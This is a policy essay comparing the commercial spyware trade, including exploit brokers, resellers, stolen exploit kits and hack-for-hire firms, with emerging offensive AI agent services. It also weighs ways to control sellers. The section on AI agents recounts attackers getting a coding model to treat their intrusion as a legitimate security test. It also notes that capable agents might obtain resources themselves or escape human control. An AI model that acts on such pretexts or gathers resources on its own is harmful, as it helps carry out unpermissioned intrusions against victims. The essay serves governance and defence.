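# Lessons from the commercial spyware market for controlling offensive AI agent services

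## What spyware firms sell, and what an offensive AI agent service sells

Commercial spyware is software that private firms sell, mostly to governments, for secretly collecting data from phones and computers. It is one kind of intrusion tool, a product or service that gives remote access to a device or network without its owner's consent. Diplomatic texts call such a tool a "commercial cyber intrusion capability". The trade drew wide attention in the early 2010s, after the Arab Spring, when reports described governments using spyware they had bought against journalists and opposition leaders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that over 80 countries had bought spyware in the previous decade. Nobody outside the industry knows its annual revenue, as Korzak (2026) notes in *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware*.

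An offensive AI agent, which is newer than commercial spyware, is an AI system that plans and carries out the steps of an intrusion with little human direction. A firm offers an offensive AI agent service if it sells such an agent, access to one, or the operations the agent performs.

Vendors are firms that develop and sell finished intrusion tools. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) reported that the company was tracking about 40 spyware vendors. Most of what outsiders know about how the business works internally concerns two of them. NSO Group, an Israeli firm, makes Pegasus, and its manuals and product descriptions became public through a lawsuit that WhatsApp, the messaging service, brought in a US court. Intellexa, an alliance of companies that Tal Dilian founded in 2019, makes Predator, and its internal documents and a staff training video leaked. Both are among the most notorious vendors,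 and smaller ones may work differently.

### From a flaw to a working product

Work on a spyware product begins long before there is a customer, with the search for a vulnerability, a weakness in a device or program that somebody can use to get in. Vendors employ people to look for vulnerabilities. They also buy them from independent researchers, who could instead report the flaw to the manufacturer for a reward, and from brokers, who trade in single components. Someone then writes an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to gain access. If no fix exists yet, it is a zero-day exploit. Google knew of 72 zero-day exploits that attackers had used against its products between mid-2014 and early 2024, and attributed 35 of them to spyware vendors. It called that a lower bound.

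People who supply these components do not see how they are eventually used. They often claim, rightly or wrongly, not to know what buyers do with their goods, and they have little incentive to find out, as James Shires (2024) observes in *Principles for state approaches to commercial cyber intrusion capabilities*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House.

One exploit is seldom enough to take over a phone, because phones run each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' data. An attacker therefore needs an exploit chain, a set of exploits that work in sequence. Usually the first runs code on the phone, the second breaks out of the sandbox and the last takes full control of the device. The vendor assembles the chain but does not have to write every exploit in it. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, Google's researchers believe Intellexa bought the first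 part of one iPhone chain, because they had seen other vendors and state-backed hackers use the same code framework.

The chain puts surveillance software on the phone. That software gathers messages, emails, call records and locations, can switch on the microphone, and sends what it collects through a series of relay servers that hide the customer's identity. The vendor also builds the interface where the customer picks targets and reads the results. Intellexa got these pieces from several companies. Cytrox was known for the spyware itself, WiSpear intercepted Wi-Fi and mobile traffic, and Senpai researched targets from public sources. Some governments buy through a reseller. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* describes resellers as repackaging a whole product and adding services such as training, whereas brokers usually sell one part.

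### The licence and the support contract

An agency that buys spyware gets a limited licence. In an offer that leaked in 2022, Intellexa asked €8 million for the ability to infect Android phones and iPhones through a link that the target had to open. The customer could watch ten phones at once and make 100 infections in all. The phones had to be in the customer's own country and use its SIM cards; adding SIM cards from five more countries cost €1.2 million. Spyware that survived a restart of the phone cost another €3 million, and according to Google many customers do without it and reinfect the target instead. Intellexa would also set up the hardware, train the users and, for the first year, replace any exploit that a security fix disabled. NSO's prices were similar, at up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to its WhatsApp methods, according to court papers cited in The Record's *Testimony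 from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*.

The fullest account of how Pegasus is used day to day is Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), which rests largely on NSO's own documents. The control panel and the servers that store the collected data are on the customer's premises, but NSO runs much of the rest. Its White Services department anonymously registers the accounts, domains and servers that deliver the spyware, with a separate set for each customer. An operator at the customer agency enters a phone number. The system identifies the type of phone, checks the number's country code and the phone's current location against the licence, and proposes a broad method, often without revealing which exploit it will use. Once the operator approves, the system carries out the remaining steps. NSO's policy bars most customers from targeting American or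 Israeli numbers, though the technology would allow it. A customer who wants more countries needs approval from NSO and, most likely, from an export authority.

Any update from a phone's maker can break an infection method, so NSO has to keep supplying new ones. Amnesty International concludes that Pegasus cannot run without NSO's continuing involvement. If a vendor withdraws its support, the customer's spyware will therefore eventually be unable to infect phones.

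How much a spyware vendor sees of its customers' operations is disputed. NSO assures customers in its product description that its support centre receives security alerts from every system but cannot view targets or collected data. WhatsApp's lawyers, citing sworn testimony, argued that customers had a "minimal" role because they only entered a number and pressed a button, while NSO had set up and controlled the servers and accounts used to deliver the spyware. An NSO spokesman answered that only clients operate the system and that no employee has access to the intelligence it gathers. These accounts are partly compatible, because a firm can run the delivery system without reading the data collected. The testimony is strong evidence that NSO ran that system, but only weak evidence that it read the data.

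Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analyses an Intellexa training video from mid-2023 in which an instructor uses ordinary remote-desktop software to enter what he calls a live customer environment, one of at least ten systems on his list. The logs on his screen include a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, with the target's internet address. A login page for the customer's own control panel is open in another window. Amnesty International cautions that the video does not establish such access for all clients or at all times. A lawyer for Dilian replied that his client had committed no crime and had not "operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else". Vendors have a legal motive for insisting that they stay out of customers' operations, since a firm that takes a direct part may be liable when a customer abuses the product.

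### The parts of an offensive AI agent service

The AI service is built around a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that can write prose and code and draw up plans. The ordinary software around the model is called scaffolding. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how the two work together. The model receives a goal, produces a plan and picks a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The scaffolding executes the action and returns the result. The model then assesses the result and chooses the next step. The system can also store notes for later. An agent can repeat this loop to carry out dozens of actions in sequence without human input.

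With the right scaffolding, a general-purpose model and ordinary security tools can do much of the work of an advanced intrusion team, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. Just Security recounts a 2025 campaign in which attackers used a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic in this way, with scaffolding they had built themselves. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

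The agent also needs access to a model, cloud computing, outside tools and, often, hosting and payment services to run, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. People usually obtain these, but a more capable agent might obtain them itself. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Kraprayoon (2026) considers the possibility of people losing control of such a system for a sustained period.

The customer still sets the goal, much as a Pegasus operator supplies a phone number. Pegasus then applies a method that NSO's engineers prepared beforehand and must replace when it fails, whereas an agent can work out a method for the particular target. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April 2026, the model had already found and exploited zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser and had joined several of them into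 chains. In the spyware trade, researchers, brokers and a vendor's engineers divide that work. The model alone does not replace the other things a spyware vendor sells, such as anonymous relays, a control panel and telephone support.

### Four forms of sale

A seller can offer such an agent in several ways, which differ mainly in where the model runs and so in what the seller can observe.

Under hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers. The customer sends requests over the internet, and the provider can log them, limit them or end the service. Anthropic at first opened a preview of Mythos only to a group of organisations that maintain critical software, and added 150 more in June 2026. Requests show the provider what the customer is asking the model to do, but may not show who the customer is or whose network the model is acting on. Even so, providers have been able to see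 more than victims have. According to a report by the security firm Check Point, covered by Defense One (2026), when criminals used AI in break-ins, their own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring usually exposed the model's role, rather than the victims' defences.

A vendor could instead install the whole system, including the model, at the customer's site. This is an extrapolation from the spyware trade, where governments want to keep their targets secret even from the supplier. The vendor would have to own the model or use an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run beyond its maker's control. After delivery, the vendor would see only what the customer allowed, unless it had secretly arranged further access, as the Intellexa video suggests is possible. It is unclear how much support the customer would still need. Pegasus customers are tied to NSO because they depend on it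 for fresh exploits, and an agent that finds its own way into targets' systems would need fewer of these from its vendor.

The customer may instead pay for a result and buy no software. Hackers-for-hire already work like this, and the diplomats who run the Pall Mall Process, a British and French effort on intrusion tools, count them as part of the same market. The seller runs the agent, chooses the steps and sees everything, including the identity of the target, so it could hardly claim not to know how the agent was used. Csernatoni and Pawlak think that contractors and commercial security firms may be among the first to adopt offensive agents, which would make it harder to tell a state's operation from a company's.

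Criminals also sell offensive AI services. They can resell access to a commercial model through accounts opened under false names, or adapt an open-weight model to assist with attacks and sell the result. WormGPT is a well-known example of a model marketed for malicious use. When accounts are resold, the original provider still sees the traffic, but it appears to come from the reseller instead of the real user. The original maker of an adapted open-weight model sees none of the traffic. Hackers buy purpose-built tools on the dark web, but Defense One reports that the major commercial providers remain their first choice.

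These forms can mix. Pegasus is partly an installed product and partly a managed service, and an agent's scaffolding could run on a ministry's premises while its model runs in a provider's data centre.

### The same abilities with permission

A company can hire outside penetration testers to check the security of its network by breaking into it. Like intruders, they look for flaws, exploit them and see how far they can get. An AI agent that is good at this will also be good at breaking into networks without their owners' permission.

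Shires proposes sorting such activity by permission. An intrusion is permissioned if the user, owner or operator of the device, system or network has agreed to it, and unpermissioned otherwise. (His wording is slightly loose, because an intrusion "without at least one of these permissions" could also describe the hacking of a company phone with the employer's consent but without the employee's knowledge.) A manufacturer's consent does not count, so a back door that a phone maker builds for a government does not make an intrusion permissioned.

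Shires avoids the more familiar terms "dual use" and "authorised" because both are ambiguous. "Dual use" can mean military and civilian, or legitimate and illegitimate, and governments and human rights groups disagree deeply about which state hacking is legitimate. "Authorised" can be confused with having a warrant. A police force that hacks a suspect's phone on a judge's order has authorisation but not permission. Shires does not treat every unpermissioned intrusion as wrong. He wants to set apart the uses that nearly everyone supports, because fears that regulation would harm security testing have stalled earlier attempts at it. On his principles, states should encourage the permissioned market and should not hire companies to carry out unpermissioned intrusions independently on their behalf. This would rule out the third form of sale above when the client is a government.

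The distinction is between kinds of use, but a seller has to apply it to customers. A seller can't tell from an exploit or a model whether the target's owner has consented, because that consent is recorded in a separate contract. The attackers in the 2025 campaign took advantage of this when they got Anthropic's model to act as if it were a legitimate security tool. Shires acknowledges that any market rule based on kinds of use depends on suppliers having the knowledge, ability and incentive to tell them apart.

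### Five instruments of control

Governments, courts and companies have tried five main instruments against the sellers of intrusion tools.

- Blacklisting places a foreign firm on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of parties to whom US-origin goods and technology may go only under licence.
- Sanctions, which the US Treasury imposes, freeze a party's assets and bar US persons from dealing with it.
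- Court action seeks damages, orders or convictions, as in WhatsApp's case against NSO, where a jury awarded damages, the judge issued a permanent injunction and NSO appealed, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).
- Export licensing obliges a seller to get its government's permission before a controlled item goes abroad, and the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on arms and dual-use goods, extended it to spyware in 2013.
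- Voluntary codes set out conduct that governments or firms promise to follow without legal penalty, such as the code for states that the Pall Mall Process produced in April 2025.

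## How intrusion tools reached governments and criminals

Whether any of these instruments works depends partly on how intrusion tools reach their users. Vendors sell many of the tools directly to governments. Others have spread through middlemen, staff who changed employers, or theft. Some firms do the hacking for their clients instead of selling them tools.

### Direct sale

Many states buy intrusion tools on the open market, partly because they lack the staff to build them, according to the Atlantic Council. Files leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian vendor, include an invoice to Sudan's intelligence service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) links PARS Defense, a Turkish vendor, to attacks on iPhones in Turkey in November 2025, and links a different customer of the firm to activity in Malaysia two months later. Google names neither customer.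 Spyware vendors usually sell to governments, which suggests that both customers were government agencies, though they may have bought through a reseller.

Buyers and sellers keep such deals secret, so the best evidence of their scale comes from the attacks. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google attributed more of the 2025 zero-days to surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since it began counting. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that vendors are giving more customers than ever access to zero-days.

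Press accounts give different totals for vendors and states, but vendors lead by three in both counts. Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days, and it tied 18 of those "definitively or likely" to vendors, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Decipher's *Google* (2026) gives 15 for state espionage groups, and Google's own report attributes the remaining nine to confirmed or likely financially motivated groups. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) gives 15 for vendors and 12 for states because it counts only the firm attributions. Since 48 zero-days have no attribution, a few more identifications could reverse the order.

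The count also includes each flaw separately, even when one attack uses several. Surveillance vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, and some of the exploit chains researchers found in 2025 used three or more flaws. Researchers also recovered more complete chains than in earlier years, when they sometimes found only one link. Google gives both as reasons its figure for mobile zero-days rose from 9 to 15. Part of the vendors' apparent growth may therefore reflect longer chains and better detection.

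The vendors' total includes attacks by their customers, so if a government breaks into a phone with spyware it bought, the zero-day is counted under the vendor. The figures are therefore evidence that states are buying tools they once had to build, not that private firms have replaced states as attackers.

### Brokers and resellers

NSO's Pegasus reached government buyers in Mexico through ten resellers. According to the Atlantic Council, these companies wrote vague and misleading contracts that concealed both the product and its maker. An auditor reading one would have had trouble telling that the agency was buying spyware.

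RCS Lab, another Italian company, was reselling Hacking Team's products as early as 2012, to government agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. It later became a vendor in its own right. In 2022 the security firm Lookout determined that RCS Lab had created and sold a spyware product called Hermit. (The main text of the Atlantic Council's study describes Hermit as Hacking Team's, but a footnote to the same sentence gives Lookout's finding.)

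Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 its government got around the ban by acquiring Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it obtained technology from Intellexa through two more middlemen. Intellexa's reseller Passitora sold the product to Toru Group, a Swiss broker that operated out of the British Virgin Islands. Elsewhere, middlemen have helped vendors get around export rules, a practice called jurisdiction hopping.

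These cases come from a study of intermediaries by Jen Roberts, Sarah Graham and Lyla Renwick-Archibold, which the Atlantic Council published in March 2026. The study combined published reports with interviews and online roundtables held in autumn 2025. The participants, all anonymous, included senior staff of hacking and vulnerability research companies in the United States and Europe, and independent experts on the trade. Some were intermediaries who had connected sellers with buyers in Europe and in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence).

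The study finds that intermediaries widen access to intrusion tools and raise their prices. They take products into countries where a vendor can't sell directly or doesn't want its name to appear. They also introduce researchers who have an exploit to vendors who need one, which helps vendors build exploit chains faster. Some set up servers. Intellexa owns several such companies and still hires outside ones.

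Brokers charge for these services, and participants said each one in a chain typically adds 10 to 15 per cent to the price of an exploit. Three successive resales would therefore add 33 to 52 per cent. A company called MATIC sold Pegasus to Poland's Central Anticorruption Bureau at a markup of nearly $1.5 million. The authors think such markups put the best tools out of reach of smaller states and agencies.

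Roundtable participants also complained about quality. Buyers all want ways into iPhones and Android phones, so brokers chase the same few exploits and neglect lesser flaws that could achieve similar ends. Some brokers sell the same exploit to several vendors, which raises the chance that somebody will detect it. Once the phone's maker fixes the flaw, all of those vendors lose the exploit.

A study of this kind can't establish whether intermediaries make more sales possible than their prices prevent. Sales that a reseller made possible may leave a contract or an email behind, while sales that fell through because the price was too high usually leave no record, so the evidence for wider access will look stronger whatever the true balance. The study describes its evidence on prices as anecdotal and does not report how many people took part. The intermediaries it covers dealt with European and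 Five Eyes buyers, who are probably the easiest to find and the most willing to talk. The figure of 10 to 15 per cent comes from some insiders' memories and may not hold for a broker in Moscow. Interviews also can't show what share of all sales goes through intermediaries.

### People who change employers

Founders and staff carry know-how from one firm to another. Before founding Intellexa, Tal Dilian co-founded Circles, a phone-tracking company that later became affiliated with NSO. People who leave government also bring their experience to these firms, sometimes in other countries.

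The best-known case is Project Raven, a secret operation of the United Arab Emirates that Reuters exposed in 2019. The Emirates recruited more than a dozen former US intelligence personnel, who hacked activists, journalists, foreign governments and American citizens (Nextgov, *Lawmakers press Commerce to restrict Americans from aiding foreign spy agencies*, 2026). The Emirates lacked enough expertise of their own and hired people instead of buying a finished product, so rules on software sales would not have covered the hiring.

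Seven years later, a bipartisan group of US lawmakers was still pressing the Commerce Department to finish rules on such work. The rules would limit the technology and technical assistance that Americans and US companies could give to civilian intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other adversaries. In their letter, they complained that agencies "in many countries" could still legally hire consultants in the United States. A rule confined to adversaries might not cover another Project Raven, because the Emirates are a US partner.

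### Leaks and theft

Hacking Team lost control of its product in July 2015, when an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including emails, contracts and source code. The files also included exploits for flaws in Adobe Flash that Adobe had not yet fixed. Within days, criminals had added one of these exploits to the kits they used to infect visitors to websites. The company now trades as Memento Labs. Its chief executive recently said that a client had misused outdated versions of its malware. The Atlantic Council cites this as evidence that vendors can lose track of older versions once middlemen are involved. Criminals have also long used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a legitimate program for penetration testers.

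The thief at Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris, was the unit's general manager, Peter Williams. He had previously worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. Trenchant finds zero-day vulnerabilities, writes exploits for them and sells these to intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes countries. L3Harris created it after buying two specialist firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs, according to CyberScoop.

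According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted in his plea agreement that he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. His employer had meant to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies. Under written contracts worth up to $4 million to him, the broker paid once for each sale and then periodically for follow-on support. CyberScoop reports that he received $1.3 million, while the government estimated the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and a later judgment ordered him to pay $10 million to his former employer and its parent company.

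Trenchant's own inquiry into the leak failed badly. Zero Day, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the FBI told the company in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its tools. Trenchant opened an internal investigation and gave Williams direct oversight of it. A subordinate lost his job over the leak, while Williams kept stealing and selling code even as he met with FBI agents about the case. Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified tools. He also said that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the buyer would resell them to the Russian government, and that Williams had picked the ones he thought least likely to do harm.

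The Justice Department did not name the employer or the broker in its announcement. Zero Day identifies the employer as Trenchant and the broker as Operation Zero, a Russian firm that buys and sells exploits. On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero for acquiring eight tools that a US company had built for the government and selected allies. The number and description of the tools match the case, which firmly links Operation Zero to it.

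It is less clear where the code went next. According to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026), Treasury said that Operation Zero had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Zero Day has reported that Williams kept selling after he learned that a different broker, in South Korea, was using code he had sold earlier. If that report is right, at least some of the code had spread beyond its first buyer.

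### Two iPhone kits with several owners

In March 2026 Google described two sets of iPhone exploits that had turned up with users who had little in common. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) concerns a kit of 23 exploits, which form five complete chains and work on iPhones with software from September 2019 to December 2023. Google saw it in three places during 2025:

- In February a customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor was using parts of it in highly targeted attacks.
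- In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it in many compromised Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected iPhone users from one geographic area.
- At the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake websites, mostly about finance, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone whose owner visited.

The criminals used the exploits to install a program that searched for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. Its log messages were in Chinese, and it lacked the usual functions of a surveillance product. The criminals had apparently kept the exploits and changed the program installed with them.

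It is well established that all three had the same kit. The exploits arrived each time through the same distinctive JavaScript framework, and Google describes the later copies as identical to the first. Google says it is unclear how the kit passed between them. It infers from the sequence that there is an active market for "second hand" exploits, but it publishes no record of a sale.

The kit's origin is also partly inferred. The security firm Kaspersky had discovered a spyware campaign, Operation Triangulation, after noticing suspicious traffic from iPhones on its own office Wi-Fi. Details of two flaws used in that campaign later became public, so others could have written new exploits for them. Kaspersky's *Coruna* compares the code and concludes that one Coruna exploit is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation. Four other exploits share its code, and two of these date from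 after the campaign's discovery. Kaspersky therefore thinks that one developer or team designed the whole kit. It assumes, but does not claim to have proved, that both operations used versions of the same framework.

None of this identifies the developer, but iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026) states that the United States built the kit and that it later leaked or was stolen before its resale. iVerify is a mobile security firm that had tracked Coruna independently for several weeks. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports the American origin only as a possibility. Google found extensive comments in native English in the code, which fits iVerify's account but would also fit many other developers. The Justice Department's announcement about the exploits that Williams sold to a Russian broker does not mention Coruna,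 so it does not establish a link between them.

DarkSword, the second and newer kit, uses six vulnerabilities to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. From November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups use it against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The attacks in Turkey and Malaysia are associated with PARS Defense. The same suspected Russian group that had used Coruna used DarkSword in Ukraine.

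Small differences between the copies suggest how they spread. The group that attacked Saudi users had a faulty loader, the code that picks the right exploit for each phone. It didn't account for version 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier. Google suspects that somebody wrote this version of the loader months before the group acquired or used it. PARS Defense's loader worked properly and handled 18.7. The suspected Russian group started later than either, yet its copy supported nothing newer than 18.6. Several parties seem to have obtained the same product at different stages and then adapted it, but the differences don't show who supplied them.

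Coruna's exploits were ageing when Google first saw them. More than a year earlier, in January 2024, Apple had fixed the flaw that its newest exploit chain started with. DarkSword was newer, and at least two users already had it when Google reported its vulnerabilities to Apple in late 2025. It is therefore less likely that a previous owner passed it on after finishing with it. The timing would fit a broker selling the same exploit to several vendors, a practice the Atlantic Council's participants described, but it would also fit theft from a vendor or one of its customers.

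### Hacking for hire

Clients of hackers-for-hire need no equipment or training, so this part of the trade has been open to private buyers as well as states.

Appin, an Indian cybersecurity start-up, became one of the best-known suppliers. In November 2023 Reuters published an investigation, "How an Indian startup hacked the world". It drew on internal company emails, financial records and presentations, police files from several continents, and interviews with hundreds of people, according to 404 Media's *Reuters Takes Down Blockbuster Hacker-for-Hire Investigation After Indian Court Order*. Reuters temporarily removed the article after an Indian court issued a preliminary order, but said it stood by its reporting and would appeal.

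An association of Appin training centres also asked other websites to take down their accounts of the story. The EFF, an American digital rights group, has published a letter in which the association calls the article defamatory and says it rested solely on interviews. The documents that 404 Media lists contradict that last claim, though they do not by themselves settle every allegation in the article.

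A leaked database from a separate gang shows how such orders can reach the hackers. It recorded attacks on the private email accounts of more than 100 people, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Qatar hacked the World Cup* (2022). The victims included critics of Qatar's hosting of the World Cup. The gang's customers were private investigators working for autocratic states, for British lawyers and for the lawyers' wealthy clients. Because orders pass through an investigator, and sometimes a law firm too, the hackers may not know who ultimately wanted the emails.

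On 9 September 2026, three US lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to place the Indian companies BellTroX, CyberRoot and Sunkissed Organic Farms (formerly Appin Technology), along with Sunkissed's subsidiaries, on the Entity List (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). Their letter accuses Indian hacking groups of spying for more than fifteen years on Americans, including over 1,000 attorneys at major law firms, to manipulate lawsuits. It also cites evidence that the groups worked at the behest of Qatar's government. According to the letter, the Justice Department has so far indicted one operative.

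The letter relies on Reuters and on Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, to identify the companies. In 2020, Citizen Lab linked BellTroX to an operation it called Dark Basin, whose targets included American campaigners on climate change and net neutrality, as the group recalls in *Group of Bipartisan Lawmakers Ask US Government to Ban Several Hack-for-Hire Firms* (2026). Representatives of Sunkissed and CyberRoot did not respond to questions from Reuters.

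The lawmakers want to cut the firms off from American software, cloud infrastructure and cybersecurity tools. That could hurt a business that breaks into email accounts using rented servers and ordinary programs, if its suppliers can recognise it. A change of name can make that harder, and Appin Technology now has the name of an organic farming company.

### Chosen and unintended spread

Hacking Team chose to sell to Sudan, NSO chose to sell in Mexico through resellers, and, if the allegations are right, Appin chose to accept the jobs it did. Controls on such sales work by changing the seller's decision. A government can refuse a licence or threaten sanctions, and a court can make a sale expensive afterwards. When a reseller is involved, someone also has to find out who is behind it. For this purpose, the Atlantic Council proposes Know Your Vendor rules, which would require brokers and resellers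 to disclose their suppliers, investors and parent companies so that officials could look for ties to sanctioned firms before anyone signs a contract.

Trenchant sold only to the United States and its close allies, but its own general manager stole its exploits, so choosing customers more carefully would not have prevented the loss. Limits on how much code one person could copy might have helped, as might an investigator who did not report to a suspect. A government can also prosecute the thief and sanction the broker, as the United States did, but only after the broker has obtained the code.

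A stolen exploit can also stay useful for longer than stolen spyware. NSO has to keep replacing the methods by which Pegasus infects phones, so a thief who copied the whole system would soon have trouble using it. An exploit works for anyone who has it, on every device whose owner has not installed the fix. Coruna did not work on up-to-date iPhones, yet criminals still spread it across a large set of websites almost two years after Apple had fixed the newest flaw it used. Fixing flaws and getting people to update works against everyone who has an exploit, including those beyond the reach of courts and licensing offices.

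It is not yet clear whether Coruna and DarkSword spread through sales or through security failures. If DarkSword's developer sold it to several customers, a rule about sales might have stopped some of those sales. If one customer passed it on or a thief copied it, security failed. Until more is known, neither kit is good evidence for one kind of control over the other.

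## Five views on how to control the sellers

Researchers, campaigners and officials hold five main views on how to control firms that sell intrusion tools. Some would name and punish the worst vendors. Others want to regulate everyone who supplies or finances a vendor. A third group wants to bind states by international law. Several governments, which buy these tools themselves, would rather steer the trade than suppress it. People who hold the newest view, which comes from work on AI, doubt that controlling sellers can be the main protection.

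### Press the worst firms by name

In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Feldstein and Kot (2023) argue for pressing individual firms. By their count, at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies, bought spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. (Digital forensics tools extract data from seized phones.) Feldstein and Kot see little chance that most governments with spyware will change their behaviour, because the tools are tempting and misuse rarely has legal consequences. They conclude that the realistic course is to limit what these governments can buy.

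Sellers are easier to reach than buyers because most of the technology comes from companies in liberal democracies. Of the 74 governments, 56 bought from firms based in or connected to Israel. The top vendors also depend on international private equity. In 2021 the United States put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli vendor, on the Entity List. Feldstein and Kot took NSO's later financial trouble as evidence that economic pressure works, and the listing as a warning to other vendors. They want the United States to persuade its allies to copy the list, starting with a European equivalent and sanctions on the same firms.

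They accept that other vendors will replace a firm that fails, and their own data show governments moving from Hacking Team and FinFisher, a German vendor, to NSO and its rivals. But they argue that the replacement may be a worse product. If pressure forced Egypt or the United Arab Emirates to buy cruder spyware from a small firm, they would count that as a good result. By this reasoning, a blacklist can succeed without reducing the number of vendors, as long as abusive governments find it harder to get the best tools. That requires a lasting gap in quality between the top vendors and the rest, but criminals' use of the Coruna kit against iPhones shows that advanced exploits can turn up far from the top of the market.

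Besides blacklists, Feldstein and Kot want shared registers of surveillance companies, mandatory human rights checks by vendors, and a tougher American policy towards security partners, such as Bahrain and Morocco, that critics accuse of spying on opponents.

### Regulate the whole supply chain

The Atlantic Council's researchers have studied the same turnover of firms. Their main recommendation is that governments regulate the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, instead of playing "whack-a-mole" with one firm at a time. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) describes their map of this network, which shows the connections between 435 entities in 42 countries.

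Feldstein and Kot quote an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which found three companies named Intellexa, registered in Greece, Ireland and the British Virgin Islands. All three belonged to Thalestris, an Irish holding company partly funded by another company in the British Virgin Islands, which Tal Dilian and two associates ultimately controlled. A government that blacklisted only the Greek company would have left the others free to trade.

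A blacklist covers only the companies named on it, and their owners can register a new company in a country with looser rules and staff it with the same people. If they can do this faster than officials can add names, the list will always be out of date. The Atlantic Council's Know Your Vendor rules would instead apply to every broker and reseller, including those nobody has yet accused of anything.

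In July 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) applied this reasoning to frontier AI, the most capable models. Its starting point was a press report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of three Chinese companies. The parent companies were on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the export rules for AI did not extend to subsidiaries. The article makes four proposals:

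- Know Your Vendor rules should extend down the whole chain of AI resellers and business customers.
- Officials should track the officers and controlling owners of restricted firms when they move to new companies.
- The US Treasury's screening of American investment abroad, which mainly concerns semiconductors, should also cover offensive AI.
- The United States should act with its allies, because limits on three American companies achieve little if Chinese laboratories can fill the gap.

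The comparison is loose. In the spyware trade, the seller usually hides behind a new company, while in the Singapore case the customer did. Rules that reveal who is behind a vendor will not identify its customers, so an AI provider would also need Know Your Customer checks. The article is also mainly about keeping American models from Chinese companies, some of which American firms accuse of training rival models on those models' output, and it does not examine firms that sell intrusions. Still, it gives good reason to expect customers of any product to use subsidiaries to get around rules based on names and countries.

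### Adopt binding international rules

In *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Catherine Amirfar (2026) calls on states to make spyware governance a top political priority and to work towards a "binding, enforceable regulatory framework". She is deputy chair of a panel of lawyers that advises a coalition of governments on media freedom. In June 2026 the panel published its own advice to states on spyware and journalists.

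In *Spyware Out of the Shadows*, a 2023 Just Security article, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, and her co-author Jones argue that spyware can seriously violate human rights law but that victims have almost no way to enforce that law. Some vendors have accepted the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which have no binding enforcement mechanism. Laws in France, Britain and elsewhere that require companies to look for human rights risks generally require nothing beyond reporting. A victim who sues a vendor may fail because the spy was a foreign state agency with immunity, or because the sale and the hacking took place in different countries. Export control agreements cover too few states and often require them only to "take into account" human rights. In the position paper behind the article, the special rapporteur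 calls the current response "fractured and inadequate".

Ní Aoláin and Jones therefore propose a treaty, or similar laws in a large number of countries, that would oblige states to regulate the companies. A developer would have to investigate its customers and show there was no real risk that they would use the spyware to breach human rights. If it failed to do so, anyone whose device the spyware infected could sue the company in a domestic court. The rules would also require spyware to collect only certain data instead of everything on a phone, flag apparent misuse, keep a record that its user could not edit, and have a kill switch that let the manufacturer stop misuse. A kill switch is probably practical for a vendor like NSO, which already runs much of Pegasus for its customers, but it would be harder to guarantee for a product that works without its maker.

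They do not expect repressive governments to join. They reason that vendors like to be based in democracies, which are stable and good for business. If most of the vendors' home countries and customers adopted the rules, each vendor would have to choose between trading with those governments and trading only with the rest, and most would choose the regulated market. Vendors would then demand credible guarantees from customers, who would have to reform their agencies to keep their access. This depends on how much a vendor could earn outside the system. Most of the buyers Feldstein and Kot counted are autocracies, but their count doesn't measure how much each government spends.

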